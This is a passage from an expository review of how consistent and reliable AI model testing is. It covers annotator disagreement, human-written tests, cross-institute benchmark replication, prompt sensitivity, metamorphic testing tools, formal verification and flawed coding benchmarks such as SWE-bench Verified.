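Researchers have mostly dealt with disagreement by discarding the disputed items or taking a vote. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more dependable but narrows the test. Chen and colleagues dropped 92 of their 190 supposedly harmless pairs because people could not agree on edits that add length. Earlier research found that language models that grade text are sensitive to length, so the average invariance score of 94.5% excludes a kind of change that might well have lowered it. Chen and colleagues describe their invariance scores as upper bounds.

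Taking a majority vote keeps the disputed items but hides the disagreement about them. In the second batch of longer sentences, the majority said that only 5 of the 46 edits had changed the claim, while the dissenting annotator saw a change in 32. If a model changed its verdict on exactly those 32 pairs, it would be right every time by that annotator's reading, but a tester who followed the majority would count at least 27 of the verdict changes as failures. Adding more annotators would show how common each reading is, but not which one the model ought to follow.

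The majority can also lack the knowledge a case requires. The two people who labelled the power-grid photographs could spot an absurd snowflake, but couldn't reliably tell whether a cracked insulator was still visibly cracked. Experts at the company therefore reviewed every picture the two had passed, and rejected those in which a defect had vanished or a new one had appeared. Without this review, the two labellers could have agreed on every picture and still approved a test that penalised a model for correctly reporting no defect.

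Even for simple pictures, people can only report what they see. If someone blurs a photograph of a house number 5 beyond recognition, the number on the house is still 5. A model that answers "3" is wrong, but a person could not read the number from that picture either. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the tester wants the model to match human sight or to identify the actual number.

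## People writing tests, and teams repeating them

The annotators in the last section judged changes that someone else had made. An ad hoc tester also chooses which of the model's abilities to test and then which changes to make. To see how much these choices vary, some researchers have given people a model and recorded what they tested. Other evidence comes from teams that ran what was meant to be the same test and compared their results.

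### Eighteen people and one model

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours, including instructions, to test a version of the language model BERT trained to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. The participants all had at least a graduate course's worth of experience with language processing, but only one had worked on this task before. Six people worked unaided. Another six received a short list of abilities to test, such as handling negation or the order of events. The last six received the list and a tool that turns a sentence template into many test cases.

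| | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 3.4 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 ± 5.6 | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 198 ± 96 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 ± 0.7 | 7.5 ± 1.9 | 7.8 ± 1.1 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
| Total severity | 10.8 ± 3.8 | 21.7 ± 5.7 | 23.7 ± 4.2 |

Because time was short, the researchers asked for simple tests with a known answer rather than invariance checks. One such test was a pair of questions that the model should recognise as different. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people choose what to test, but provides little evidence about how they would judge invariance.

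The participants also rated the severity of their own bugs, from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model in use should have it). The table counts a bug as worth fixing if the participant who found it rated it at least 3. Someone who had written no tests rated the bugs again and got nearly the same totals. That is reassuring, although raters can again reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual bugs.

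Most of the improvement came from the list of things to test, a small piece of standardisation that involves no automation. People who had the list found 3.3 more bugs on average than people without it. The templates added only 0.7, which could easily be chance with six people in each group.

The unaided testers covered typos, vocabulary, synonyms and, in a few cases, who did what to whom. None tested the order of events. In the researchers' own tests, the model treated "before" and "after" as interchangeable in 98% of cases, and an unaided tester could have approved it without discovering this.

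If the ± figures are standard deviations, the aids also made testers' bug counts more similar. The standard deviation would be about half the average count for unaided testers and about a seventh for testers with both aids. Ribeiro and colleagues report only the counts, not whether testers found the same bugs.

Even testers who cover the same ability can reach opposite conclusions. Ribeiro and colleagues compared BERT with a similar model, RoBERTa, on two tests of whether a model understands time. The two models had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, at 91.1% and 91.3%. On pairs that contrasted "is" with "used to be", BERT failed 61.8% of the time and RoBERTa 96.8%. On pairs about someone's life before and after taking up a job, BERT failed every time and RoBERTa never did. A tester who wrote only one of these tests would prefer BERT if it was the first and RoBERTa if it was the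 second.

The researchers also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment model. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, about a quarter of them invariance checks, and had time to run about 20. Many overlapped with the researchers' earlier tests of that model, often using different templates. Others were new, such as whether the model correctly interprets a hashtag like "#IHateYou". The team found many bugs it had not known about, even though it had already tested the model extensively. There was no comparison group, so the team might have found some of those bugs in another five hours of its usual testing.

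### Language models that suggest cases

Later tools used a language model to help people think of cases. In AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced in 2022, a language model proposes tests and a person gives feedback on them. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey, reports that AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs.

A successor, AdaTest++, added more ways for people to steer the search. For *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), six practitioners from a large technology company used it to audit a sentiment classifier and a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. In the first task, they looked for bias against groups of people. One failure was that the classifier rated "I am a garbage collector" as negative. Participants started with topic folders that the researchers had set up, some of which already contained passing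 and failing tests.

Both tools were built to find more failures, and a tool can do that while making testers less consistent with each other. If two people start with different examples and the language model helps each pursue their own idea, they may end up with long lists of failures that hardly overlap. To measure consistency, a study would have to compare the lists, or ask each participant whether the model being tested is fit for use and compare the answers.

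### One benchmark, three institutes

A benchmark, a published set of questions with a scoring rule, ought to leave less room for choice. In October and November 2024, government AI safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B on the same benchmarks. The table gives their results, taken from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer.

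| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Prompts for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. The three teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how each program extracted the final answer and how much text it allowed the model to write. After Singapore corrected its figure, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

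The UK and US reported error bars of about half a point, too small to suggest a gap of this size. These usually show how much a score might change with a different sample of questions, and don't account for a program failing to detect correct answers.

The SQuAD2.0 scores differed by up to 9.4 points because the three institutes had deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The US team had spent extra time improving its prompt and had also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed to its lead. None of the teams had made an error, so debugging would not have made the scores agree.

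The network's later exercises provide less evidence of this kind because the members divided the work. In the second, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), participants from nine jurisdictions tested two models' safeguards in ten languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) points out that Singapore's institute ran both models on its own platform for every language. Kenya's institute labelled the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. A shared exercise like this can produce uniform results, but it cannot show whether teams working separately would have reached them.

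### Prompt wording and rigid scoring

Many studies have found that a language model's score depends on how the tester words or formats the question. In *Flaw or Artifact*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a multiple-choice science test on which labelling the options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four models. They suspected that the scoring was often at fault. A scoring program that accepts only one exact form of an answer will mark a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently.

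To find out, they tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the prompt for each. They scored most of the results in two ways. The traditional method either matched the text of the answer or, for multiple choice, compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. The other method used a second language model to judge whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

On the science test, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small model, ranged from 25% to 90% under traditional scoring, depending on the prompt. The standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 percentage points to half a point when the second model did the scoring. For the four models that both methods could score, the average correlation between the rankings from two prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

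The correction worked better on some benchmarks than on others. On GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On a mathematics benchmark, the correlation was already 0.96 under traditional scoring, because the scoring program there could recognise two forms of the same expression as equal. A carefully written scoring program can therefore do as well as a language model, at least where the answers are mathematical.

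Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring and not from the models. That is convincing for average scores, but an invariance check tests whether individual answers stay the same, and their own data support the conclusion less well there. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. On average, the model was right under some prompts and wrong under others for 27% of the questions, and on GPQA that share was 48%. Rigid matching can't be the reason, since people did the marking. Gains on some questions probably cancelled losses on others, which would leave the average almost unchanged.

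A tester who compares average scores could therefore call one of these models robust to rewording, while another who compares answers question by question could call it unstable.

### Swapping names

Testers often look for bias by changing the name or description of a person and checking whether the model's answer changes. The result depends heavily on the rest of the sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon on short sentences such as "I am a black woman", with different groups filled in. These tests showed no difference between groups, because all three models always answered "neutral". When the researchers swapped first names in real tweets to airlines, however, Google's model changed its answer for 15.1% of tweets, Amazon's for 9.1% and Microsoft's for 2.4%.

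Those figures also depend on the threshold for failure. The researchers counted a changed answer only if the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1, so a tester with a lower threshold might report more failures. A changed answer is not by itself evidence of discrimination, because some of the swaps replaced one woman's name with another's, which tests whether names in general affect the model's answers.

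To find discrimination, a tester has to count wrong choices of men and wrong choices of women separately. Ribeiro and colleagues told a question-answering model that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, then asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. For "secretary" the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. Someone who pooled the two kinds of error would report error rates of about 46% for "doctor" and 32% for "secretary", which look like poor reading and hide the stereotype.

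### The same model, run again

Two teams can also get different results because the model doesn't always give the same output. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third exercise, which tested AI agents (models that can use software tools to carry out a task). In one part, two unnamed models each made ten attempts at 79 computer-security puzzles from the Intercode benchmark. Model F solved 45 of the puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same with 39.

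The figures give a rough estimate of how often two testers would disagree if each ran every puzzle once. For a puzzle with one success in ten attempts, 20% of the possible pairs of attempts give different results, and this rises to 56% for a puzzle with five successes. Two testers running Model F would therefore disagree on between 9 and 25 of the 79 puzzles on average, even if they followed the same procedure.

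Repeated attempts reduce this problem, but the tester must then choose how to score them. If a puzzle counts as solved when any of the ten attempts succeeds, Model F scores 57 percentage points higher than if all ten must succeed, because the 45 puzzles with mixed results count only under the first rule. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider this more generous rule, which suits a tester who wants to know what an attacker could eventually achieve, though someone who needs a dependable tool would prefer the strict one. Seah and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

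Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, had different effects in different parts of the exercise. South Korea's institute varied it from 0 to 1 in tests of fraud and leaked information and saw no significant difference in one model's behaviour. On the security puzzles, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F was much less affected. Model F also ran with two other settings that prevented it from choosing unlikely words, and Seah and colleagues think those settings may explain why temperature affected it less.

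Some failures had little to do with either model. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. A better agent could probably have worked around many of these faults, so some of the failures still reflected the models' limits. But a tester who counted only successes would have attributed all of them to the model.

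The institutes in the exercise divided up the analysis, which led to two readings of the same results. One analysis used a statistical model of all the runs and found that neither changing the prompt nor removing a tool had a significant effect. Another compared success rates directly and concluded that the original prompt worked best. On Intercode, Model E's rate fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one of the new prompts. Both analyses can be right, because a real drop can be too small to distinguish from chance. A developer's decision about the prompt might well depend on which analysis they read.

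### What standards and guidance settle

Published standards could prevent some of these disagreements by making the choices in advance, but so far they mostly require testers to make them. A draft from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations". The definition applies only once someone has specified the perturbations.

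ISO (2025) also has a technical specification for testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, under which testers choose their techniques according to risk. Two firms that assess the risks differently can both follow it and run different tests. An earlier ISO report (2020) covers both metamorphic testing and exploratory testing, in which testers design each test based on the last one, so ad hoc testing is a recognised technique too.

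In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), helps each organisation design an assessment around its own needs. This may make the assessments more useful to the organisations, but not easier to compare.

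The most specific advice comes from the network of institutes, which has renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its guidance of July 2026, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), deals with most of the choices in this section:

| Choice | Advice |
|---|---|
| Scoring rules and grader | Always keep them comparable |
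| Prompts and settings | Keep them constant or adapt them to each model, depending on the aim |
| Temperature | Document and justify it |
| Attempts per question | Make several, as the budget allows |
| Average or worst case | Average for typical performance, worst case for risk |
| Interpretation of the result | Outside the scope |

Only the first row comes close to a fixed rule. It would have helped with the GSM8K results if the three institutes had shared one scoring program, because teams that each keep their own scoring constant can still disagree. The SQuAD2.0 gap would have remained, since the US team could say it was measuring the model's best performance and the others could say they were measuring something closer to ordinary use. The guidance also contains no pass marks, because interpretation is out of scope.

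NAAIMES also warns that outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests for processing. A tester therefore can't remove all run-to-run variation by changing the settings.

Another piece of advice is to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This helps catch mistakes like the one in Singapore's first GSM8K score, but it can also create artificial agreement. A team that looks for bugs only when its result differs sharply from the published score will fix errors that widen the gap and miss those that narrow it.

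UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the institutes agreed others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, but did not agree on how flexible a template for reports should be.

### Separating the model from the procedure

If one team tests model A and another tests model B, their scores can't show which model is better unless the two procedures are equivalent. Suppose the first team uses procedure P and gets 80% for model A, while the second uses procedure Q and gets 74% for model B. Model A appears to be six points ahead. Now suppose that each team also tests the other model:

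| | Procedure P | Procedure Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 72% |
| Model B | 82% | 74% |

Model B is two points better under both procedures, and both models score eight points higher under P than under Q. The original comparison ranked the models in the wrong order. Statisticians call a design crossed when every model goes through every procedure.

A crossed design can also show that the ranking depends on the procedure, as it would if model A won under P and model B won under Q. Testers would then have to decide which procedure better matches the intended use. But a reversal of a point or two might only be run-to-run variation, so each combination needs several runs. The first GSM8K comparison was simpler, with one model and three procedures. It could show that the procedures differed, but the teams had to read the model's answers to find out why.

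Hua and colleagues ran each model with the same set of prompts, so they could tell how much a ranking depended on the wording. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming tasks, where a model works inside an agent program that lets it edit files and run commands. The researchers ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 in their own companies' programs, then ran both in a third program, mini-swe-agent. The mini-swe-agent runs compare the models under the same program, and the difference between each model's two sets of runs shows how much the program matters.

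They also had a language model read every failed run and attribute the failure to the model or the task. In one task, two of the four combinations followed the instructions and reported the name "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample", even though the instructions never mentioned removing ".app". Comparing scores could not have revealed this, because a fault in the task lowers the score of any model that follows the instructions.

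With more models and benchmarks, a statistical model can estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. NIST has demonstrated this on 22 language models and three benchmarks, using a method that also estimates the difficulty of each question. The method can separate only the sources that varied in the data, so if every run used the same prompt, it cannot estimate how much the prompt matters.

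The same holds for human testers. In the CheckList experiment, each person tested one model under one condition, so there is no way to tell a skilled tester from a lucky one. The two professionals in Liao's comparison judged the same 600 networks, so we know how often they disagreed, but not how often either would have changed their own verdict on a second test. Measuring both would require several people to each test several models independently, then retest some of them without seeing their earlier notes.

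## Fixed rules applied by machine

The simplest way to stop testers from making different choices is to write the choices down once and have a program apply them to every model. The program can do this hundreds of thousands of times. The largest study of such a program, which tested language models, shows how much still depends on judgement and how often the program's alarms are false.

### From source input to alarm

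*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a metamorphic test into four steps. The program takes a source input, often from an existing collection of texts, transforms it to make a second input, runs the model on both, and checks whether the two outputs are related as the metamorphic relation requires. If they aren't, it raises an alarm.

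*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that works this way and gives an example with GPT-4o. The source input is a sentence stating that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, followed by a question about which features glaciers form. The relation is that extra spaces should not change the answer. The program adds random spaces and sends both versions to the model, with instructions to use only the sentence provided and to reply "unknown" if it doesn't contain the answer. GPT-4o replied "unknown" to the original and "cirque" to the copy with extra spaces, so the program raised an alarm.

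"Unknown" was correct because the sentence describes where glaciers form, not what they make. The other answer is true, since glaciers do carve cirques, but it breaks the instructions.

How the program compares two outputs depends on their form. If the model chooses from a few fixed labels, the labels must match exactly. Two numerical scores count as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1. For free text, a small language model scores how similar the two answers are in meaning, and they count as matching if the score passes a threshold.

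### Half a million tests

Cho and colleagues (2025) searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language software. From these they collected 191 different relations, then implemented 36 and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming how two people or things in a text are related.

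The paper reports 561,267 tests, although the totals in its tables come to 549,548. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. The rate was 14% for a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, 18% for Llama 3.1 70B and 21% for Hermes 2, an open model. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so these rates are not a guide to current models.

The average hides a range from 0 to 80% for individual relations. Here are some of them:

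| Change to the text | What the relation requires | Tasks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two entailments joined in a chain | No contradiction | 1 | 0% |
| No change | Same answer | 4 | 10% |
| Extra spaces | Same answer | 4 | 12% |
| Extra words | Same answer | 4 | 17% |
| Paraphrase | Same answer | 4 | 17% |
| Typing errors | Same answer | 4 | 21% |
| Keywords removed | Different answer | 4 | 39% |
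| Two names swapped | Opposite relation | 1 | 80% |

For the relation in the first row, if sentence A entails B and B entails C, the model must not label A and C a contradiction. This rule is lenient because two of the three possible answers satisfy it. For the last row, if the model answers, for example, that one person is another's parent, it should answer "child" when the names are swapped.

When the researchers gave the models the same text twice, the answers still failed the comparison 10% of the time. Adding words to the text, which they tested on nearly the same mix of tasks, raised the rate only to 17%. More than half of the failures with added words may therefore have had nothing to do with those words. A tester who wants to measure the effect of a change should first run the test with unchanged text, then compare the two failure rates.

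### Comparison with labelled answers

The four datasets came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could check whether the alarms coincided with wrong answers to the original texts. On average, about 53% of tests had a right answer and no alarm, 27% had a wrong answer and no alarm, 11% had a right answer and an alarm, and 10% had a wrong answer and an alarm. The relations therefore raised no alarm for almost three quarters of the wrong answers.

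The results by task, with the last two columns calculated from the paper's rounded figures, are:

| Task | Tests with an alarm | Original answer wrong | Wrong answers that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 12% | 24% | 13% |
| Entailment | 17% | 29% | 21% |
| Sentiment | 25% | 18% | 28% |
| How two things are related | 32% | 87% | 34% |

The 87% is misleading because many texts in that dataset have several correct answers. The researchers picked one at random as the label, so a model could answer correctly and still be marked wrong. In the other three tasks, alarms accompanied only 13% to 28% of wrong answers, probably because a model that gets a sentence wrong will often get its paraphrase wrong in the same way.

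Cho and colleagues describe the 11% as faults that labelled data missed, but they checked only the answer to the original text against the label. If the transformation preserves the label, a tester who also checked the answer to the transformed text against it would catch these faults too. The relations therefore add most where there are no labels.

### How many alarms are real

The three researchers read a sample of the alarms and judged 62% of the sample to be true faults. They give the sample size as 967 in their results and 937 in their introduction. They aimed to draw three alarms from each of the 324 combinations of model, task and relation, which would make 972, so some combinations presumably had fewer than three.

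Multiplying 18% by 62%, which gives about 11%, is not a valid way to estimate the share of tests that exposed a true fault, because the sample gave each combination equal weight, however many alarms it had raised. Suppose one relation raises 1,000 alarms, of which 30% are true, and another raises 10, of which 90% are true. About 60% of alarms would be true in an equal sample from each, but the real share is 309 out of 1,010, or 31%.

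The sample is also too small to reveal much about individual relations. Cho and colleagues suggest that developers prioritize three relations that raise many alarms, few of them false. Two of these apply to only one task, so the researchers read at most nine alarms for each. Even if all nine were true, the Wilson interval for the share of true alarms would run from 70% to 100%. The researchers also divided the sample among themselves and report no measure of agreement, although people often disagree about whether a rewording preserves the answer.

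False alarms are rare in metamorphic tests of ordinary programs, where a relation can be exact. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for 3 and −3, and any difference is a fault. Language has few rules this strict. False-alarm rates ranged from 0 to 57% in earlier studies of language software and from 0 to 70% in the tests with LLMorph, depending on the relation and task.

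Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. In one case, the program was supposed to misspell a word and turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made the question hard to understand. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. In question answering, 31% occurred because the program treated "unknown" and a reply with the same meaning as different answers. When the task was to say how Charles I and Charles II were related, "son" and "successor" were both correct, but the program counted them as different.

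Whether a change in wording should leave the output unchanged also depends on the form of the output. Zheng and colleagues give the example of changing "good" to "excellent" in a film review, which should leave the label "positive" unchanged. But Cho and colleagues asked for a sentiment score, which may properly rise when "great" is changed to "superb".

### The same tests run ten times

A fixed procedure can still give different results if the model's answers vary. Cho and colleagues took all 99,099 tests that had raised an alarm and ran each nine more times with the same texts. Of these, 28% raised an alarm in all ten runs and 62% in at least six. The full distribution implies that a second run would repeat about 61% of the first run's alarms.

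The researchers conclude that this variation is not a major concern. That is reasonable for the overall rate, which averages over so many tests that it should barely change between runs. But the variation matters more to a developer who wants a list of faults to fix, because about two in five entries would be missing from the next run's list. The true difference between lists may be larger, since Hermes 2 wrote many of the transformed texts and might word them differently in another run.

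False alarms caused by a faulty transformation recurred more consistently than true faults did. Of these false alarms, 46% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 21% of true faults. A garbled question stays garbled in every run, so the model keeps failing on it. A tester who kept only the alarms that recurred in every run would therefore remove much of the randomness but keep a larger share of these false alarms than of the true faults.

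### Where judgement remains

People made many decisions before the program ran. Cho and colleagues chose the 36 relations partly because they were easy to understand, and refined their prompts until the team judged the prompts good enough. The choice of task alone could change the alarm rate from 12% to 32%.

They also set the similarity thresholds after reading examples, which were pairs of answers from preliminary tests. They started with 0.6, a value borrowed from an earlier tool, and then chose thresholds that retained 75% of the true faults in those pairs, accepting that the tool would miss the rest. Two answers count as equivalent if their similarity is at least 0.8 and as different if it is at most 0.4. A pair with a similarity of 0.6 is neither, so it raises an alarm whether the relation requires the same answer or a different one.

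Users can change these thresholds, so two teams running the same software with different settings could disagree about a model. The default settings can also produce different tests for different models, because LLMorph has the model under test rewrite its own inputs for the more complex relations unless the user names another model. Two models compared this way may get different paraphrases of the same sentence, and one set may be harder than the other.

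### Properties written as code

Many useful rules don't require equal outputs. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) introduced NOMOS, a language for writing such rules and a program that tests models against them. A NOMOS specification has three parts: conditions on the inputs, ordinary Python code that runs the model, and conditions that must hold afterwards. A rule that takes k runs of the model to check is called a k-safety property.

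*Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models*, by Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, gives the example of a model that approves loans. If the model approves a person's loan, it should still approve it when that person's salary rises. Checking this requirement takes two runs of the model, one at each salary, so it is a 2-safety property.

Another example avoids a common cause of false alarms in tests with blurred pictures. If a network classifies a blurred digit correctly, it must also classify the sharp original correctly. If the blur makes the digit unreadable and the network gets it wrong, the rule does not apply, so there is no alarm. Unlike an ordinary invariance check, this check needs labels.

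NOMOS turns the specification into a test program that generates random inputs and checks the rule on each, up to a set number of tests. A later extension, LaZ, skips model runs that cannot affect the result. Each reported failure is a case in which the model broke the written rule. A run without failures does not prove that the model follows the rule on untested inputs. But after 3,000 random tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the model breaks the rule on no more than about 0.1% of inputs generated in the same way, though inputs in actual use may be quite different.

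A program can also break the written rule by chance, without being faulty. One specification tests a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program plays ten games from one starting point and ten from an easier one, higher above the ground, and must land successfully at least as often from the easier start. If it lands successfully half the time from either start, and the games are independent, it will break this rule in about 41% of tests. The specification uses the same random numbers for both sets of games, which should make chance differences smaller but won't remove them all.

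### Proofs over a range of inputs

A proof can cover every input in a range, including those that no one has tested. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, developed AuditAI to prove statements such as "this classifier is over 95% accurate when the face is turned by less than a given angle". Earlier methods' guarantees about small changes to pixels are of little use here, because turning a face by even five degrees changes many pixels a great deal.

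AuditAI uses a generative model that represents each picture as a list of numbers, called its latent code. Ideally, one of these numbers controls only the angle of the face. The classifier works from the same code, so the auditor can vary that number over a range and calculate which outputs are possible.

The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the number lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the first layer doubles it and subtracts 0.5. The result must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. If the next layer triples this and subtracts 0.6 to give the correct label's lead over its nearest rival, the lead must lie between 0.3 and 1.5. The lead is always positive, so the network outputs the correct label for every value in the range, including values that nobody has tried.

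With larger networks, the calculated range is usually wider than the true one. For example, if a layer subtracts a number from itself, the answer is always zero, but a calculation that treats the two copies as separate numbers between 0.3 and 0.7 gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. AuditAI uses a more precise version of the method, but the calculated range can still include zero when the true lead is always positive. NVIDIA's *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, a summary for a wider audience, promises a proof of whether the result is true or false, but the calculation proves neither when the range includes zero.

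Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested AuditAI on ImageNet photographs, chest X-rays, faces and pictures of towers. On ImageNet, AuditAI covered changes 25% larger than a pixel-based method did, with 88% accuracy proved for both. The gains on the other three datasets were between 19% and 24%.

The proof requires the auditor to have access to the inside of the classifier, which must also share part of its network with the generative model. Someone testing a finished commercial model over the internet can't arrange either. The proof also concerns the latent code, so if the number that should control the angle also changes the lighting, the guarantee does not describe a range of angles. NVIDIA acknowledges that AuditAI's results are only as interpretable as the generative model allows.

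The proofs may also not cover new pictures, because they apply to ranges around individual training pictures. To give users a single range, Bharadhwaj and colleagues suggest averaging the limits of these ranges and widening the result by a standard deviation at each end. A new picture can fall inside this combined range even though no proof covers it.

### Fixed tests that reject correct answers

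SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, is a clear case of a procedure that was repeatable but wrong. It isn't an invariance check, but its scoring is just as automatic. In the procedure described in *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, a model receives a program and a report of a problem with it, then changes the code to fix the problem. A fixed set of tests, which the model doesn't see, determines whether it succeeded. Three software developers had reviewed each of the 500 problems, and Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

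OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

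In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. A correct solution that used any other name would fail every time the tests ran. Changing a function's name does not affect whether the problem is solved, so the tests' verdict should have been invariant to it. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

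These errors affected some models more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description omitted. A model that had seen the answer in training could pass tests that an equally skilled model would fail without that exposure.

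Fixed tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three of the benchmark's twelve software projects reviewed proposed changes and would have rejected many that passed the tests.

OpenAI at first recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. The estimate depended on who reviewed the tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while a group of engineers found 249. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 that Epoch AI had begun reviewing the quality of benchmarks. It lists SWE-bench Verified as flawed.

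### What repeatability is good for

Repeatable tests are useful for comparing two versions of the same model. Cho and colleagues suggest running LLMorph before and after an update and looking for a significant rise in the alarm rate. If a test is faulty in the same way both times, much of the fault's effect should cancel out. But an update can also change how a faulty test affects the results. If the new version explains its answers at greater length, for example, the similarity scores may fall below 0.8 even though the answers are the same.

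Written rules also make mistakes easier to find and correct. Once the engineers had identified the unmentioned function name, anyone could check it, and a corrected test would apply to every model. If a tester judges by hand and doesn't record the reasoning, nobody else can find a mistake in it or correct it for the next model.

However, running more tests does not correct a faulty rule. If the 561,267 tests were independent, the margin of error on the 18% would be about a tenth of a percentage point. But 38% of the sampled alarms were false, and another half a million tests with the same transformations and thresholds would probably have produced false alarms at a similar rate.

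## Assessors trained on experts' verdicts

The specialists who judged small networks for *ML4ML* relied partly on visual patterns that are hard to write down as a rule a program could apply. Liao and colleagues therefore tried to learn the rule from the specialists' verdicts. They trained a second model, which they call an assessor, to take measurements of a network and output "invariant" or "not invariant". After the specialists have judged one collection of networks, the assessor judges new ones without them.

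### Turning a matrix into features

The measurements come from the five variance matrices that the specialists looked at. These matrices show how much a network's response differs between each pair of transformations. Together they have 4,805 cells, too many to learn from with only 150 networks per test, so Liao and colleagues calculated 16 summary numbers, called features, from each matrix, or 80 per network.

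The small matrix for rotations of −15, 0 and 15 degrees illustrates three of the features. Its cells were 0.10 for −15 and 0 degrees, 0.16 for 0 and 15 degrees, and 0.25 for −15 and 15 degrees.

- The mean is the average over all pairs of rotations, here 0.17.
- Discontinuity measures whether equal changes in angle produce equal differences. The program groups the pairs by how far apart their angles are and averages each group. It then squares each cell's distance from its group's average, adds up the squares and divides by the mean. Here the two pairs 15 degrees apart average 0.13, so the result is (0.03² + 0.03²) / 0.17, or about 0.01.
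- Asymmetry compares each cell with its mirror image, for example −15 and 0 degrees with 0 and 15 degrees. It is zero if the network responds to left and right tilts in the same way.

A network can have a high discontinuity and no asymmetry if a one-degree turn makes little difference near upright and a large difference at both ends of the range.

Nine of the other features describe how quickly the values change from cell to cell, and another is the share of cells above 0.15. None of the 80 features depends on the correct labels. A trained assessor can therefore work with unlabelled pictures, unlike a pass mark on robust accuracy, but its features don't directly measure whether the network's answers are right.

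### From features to a verdict

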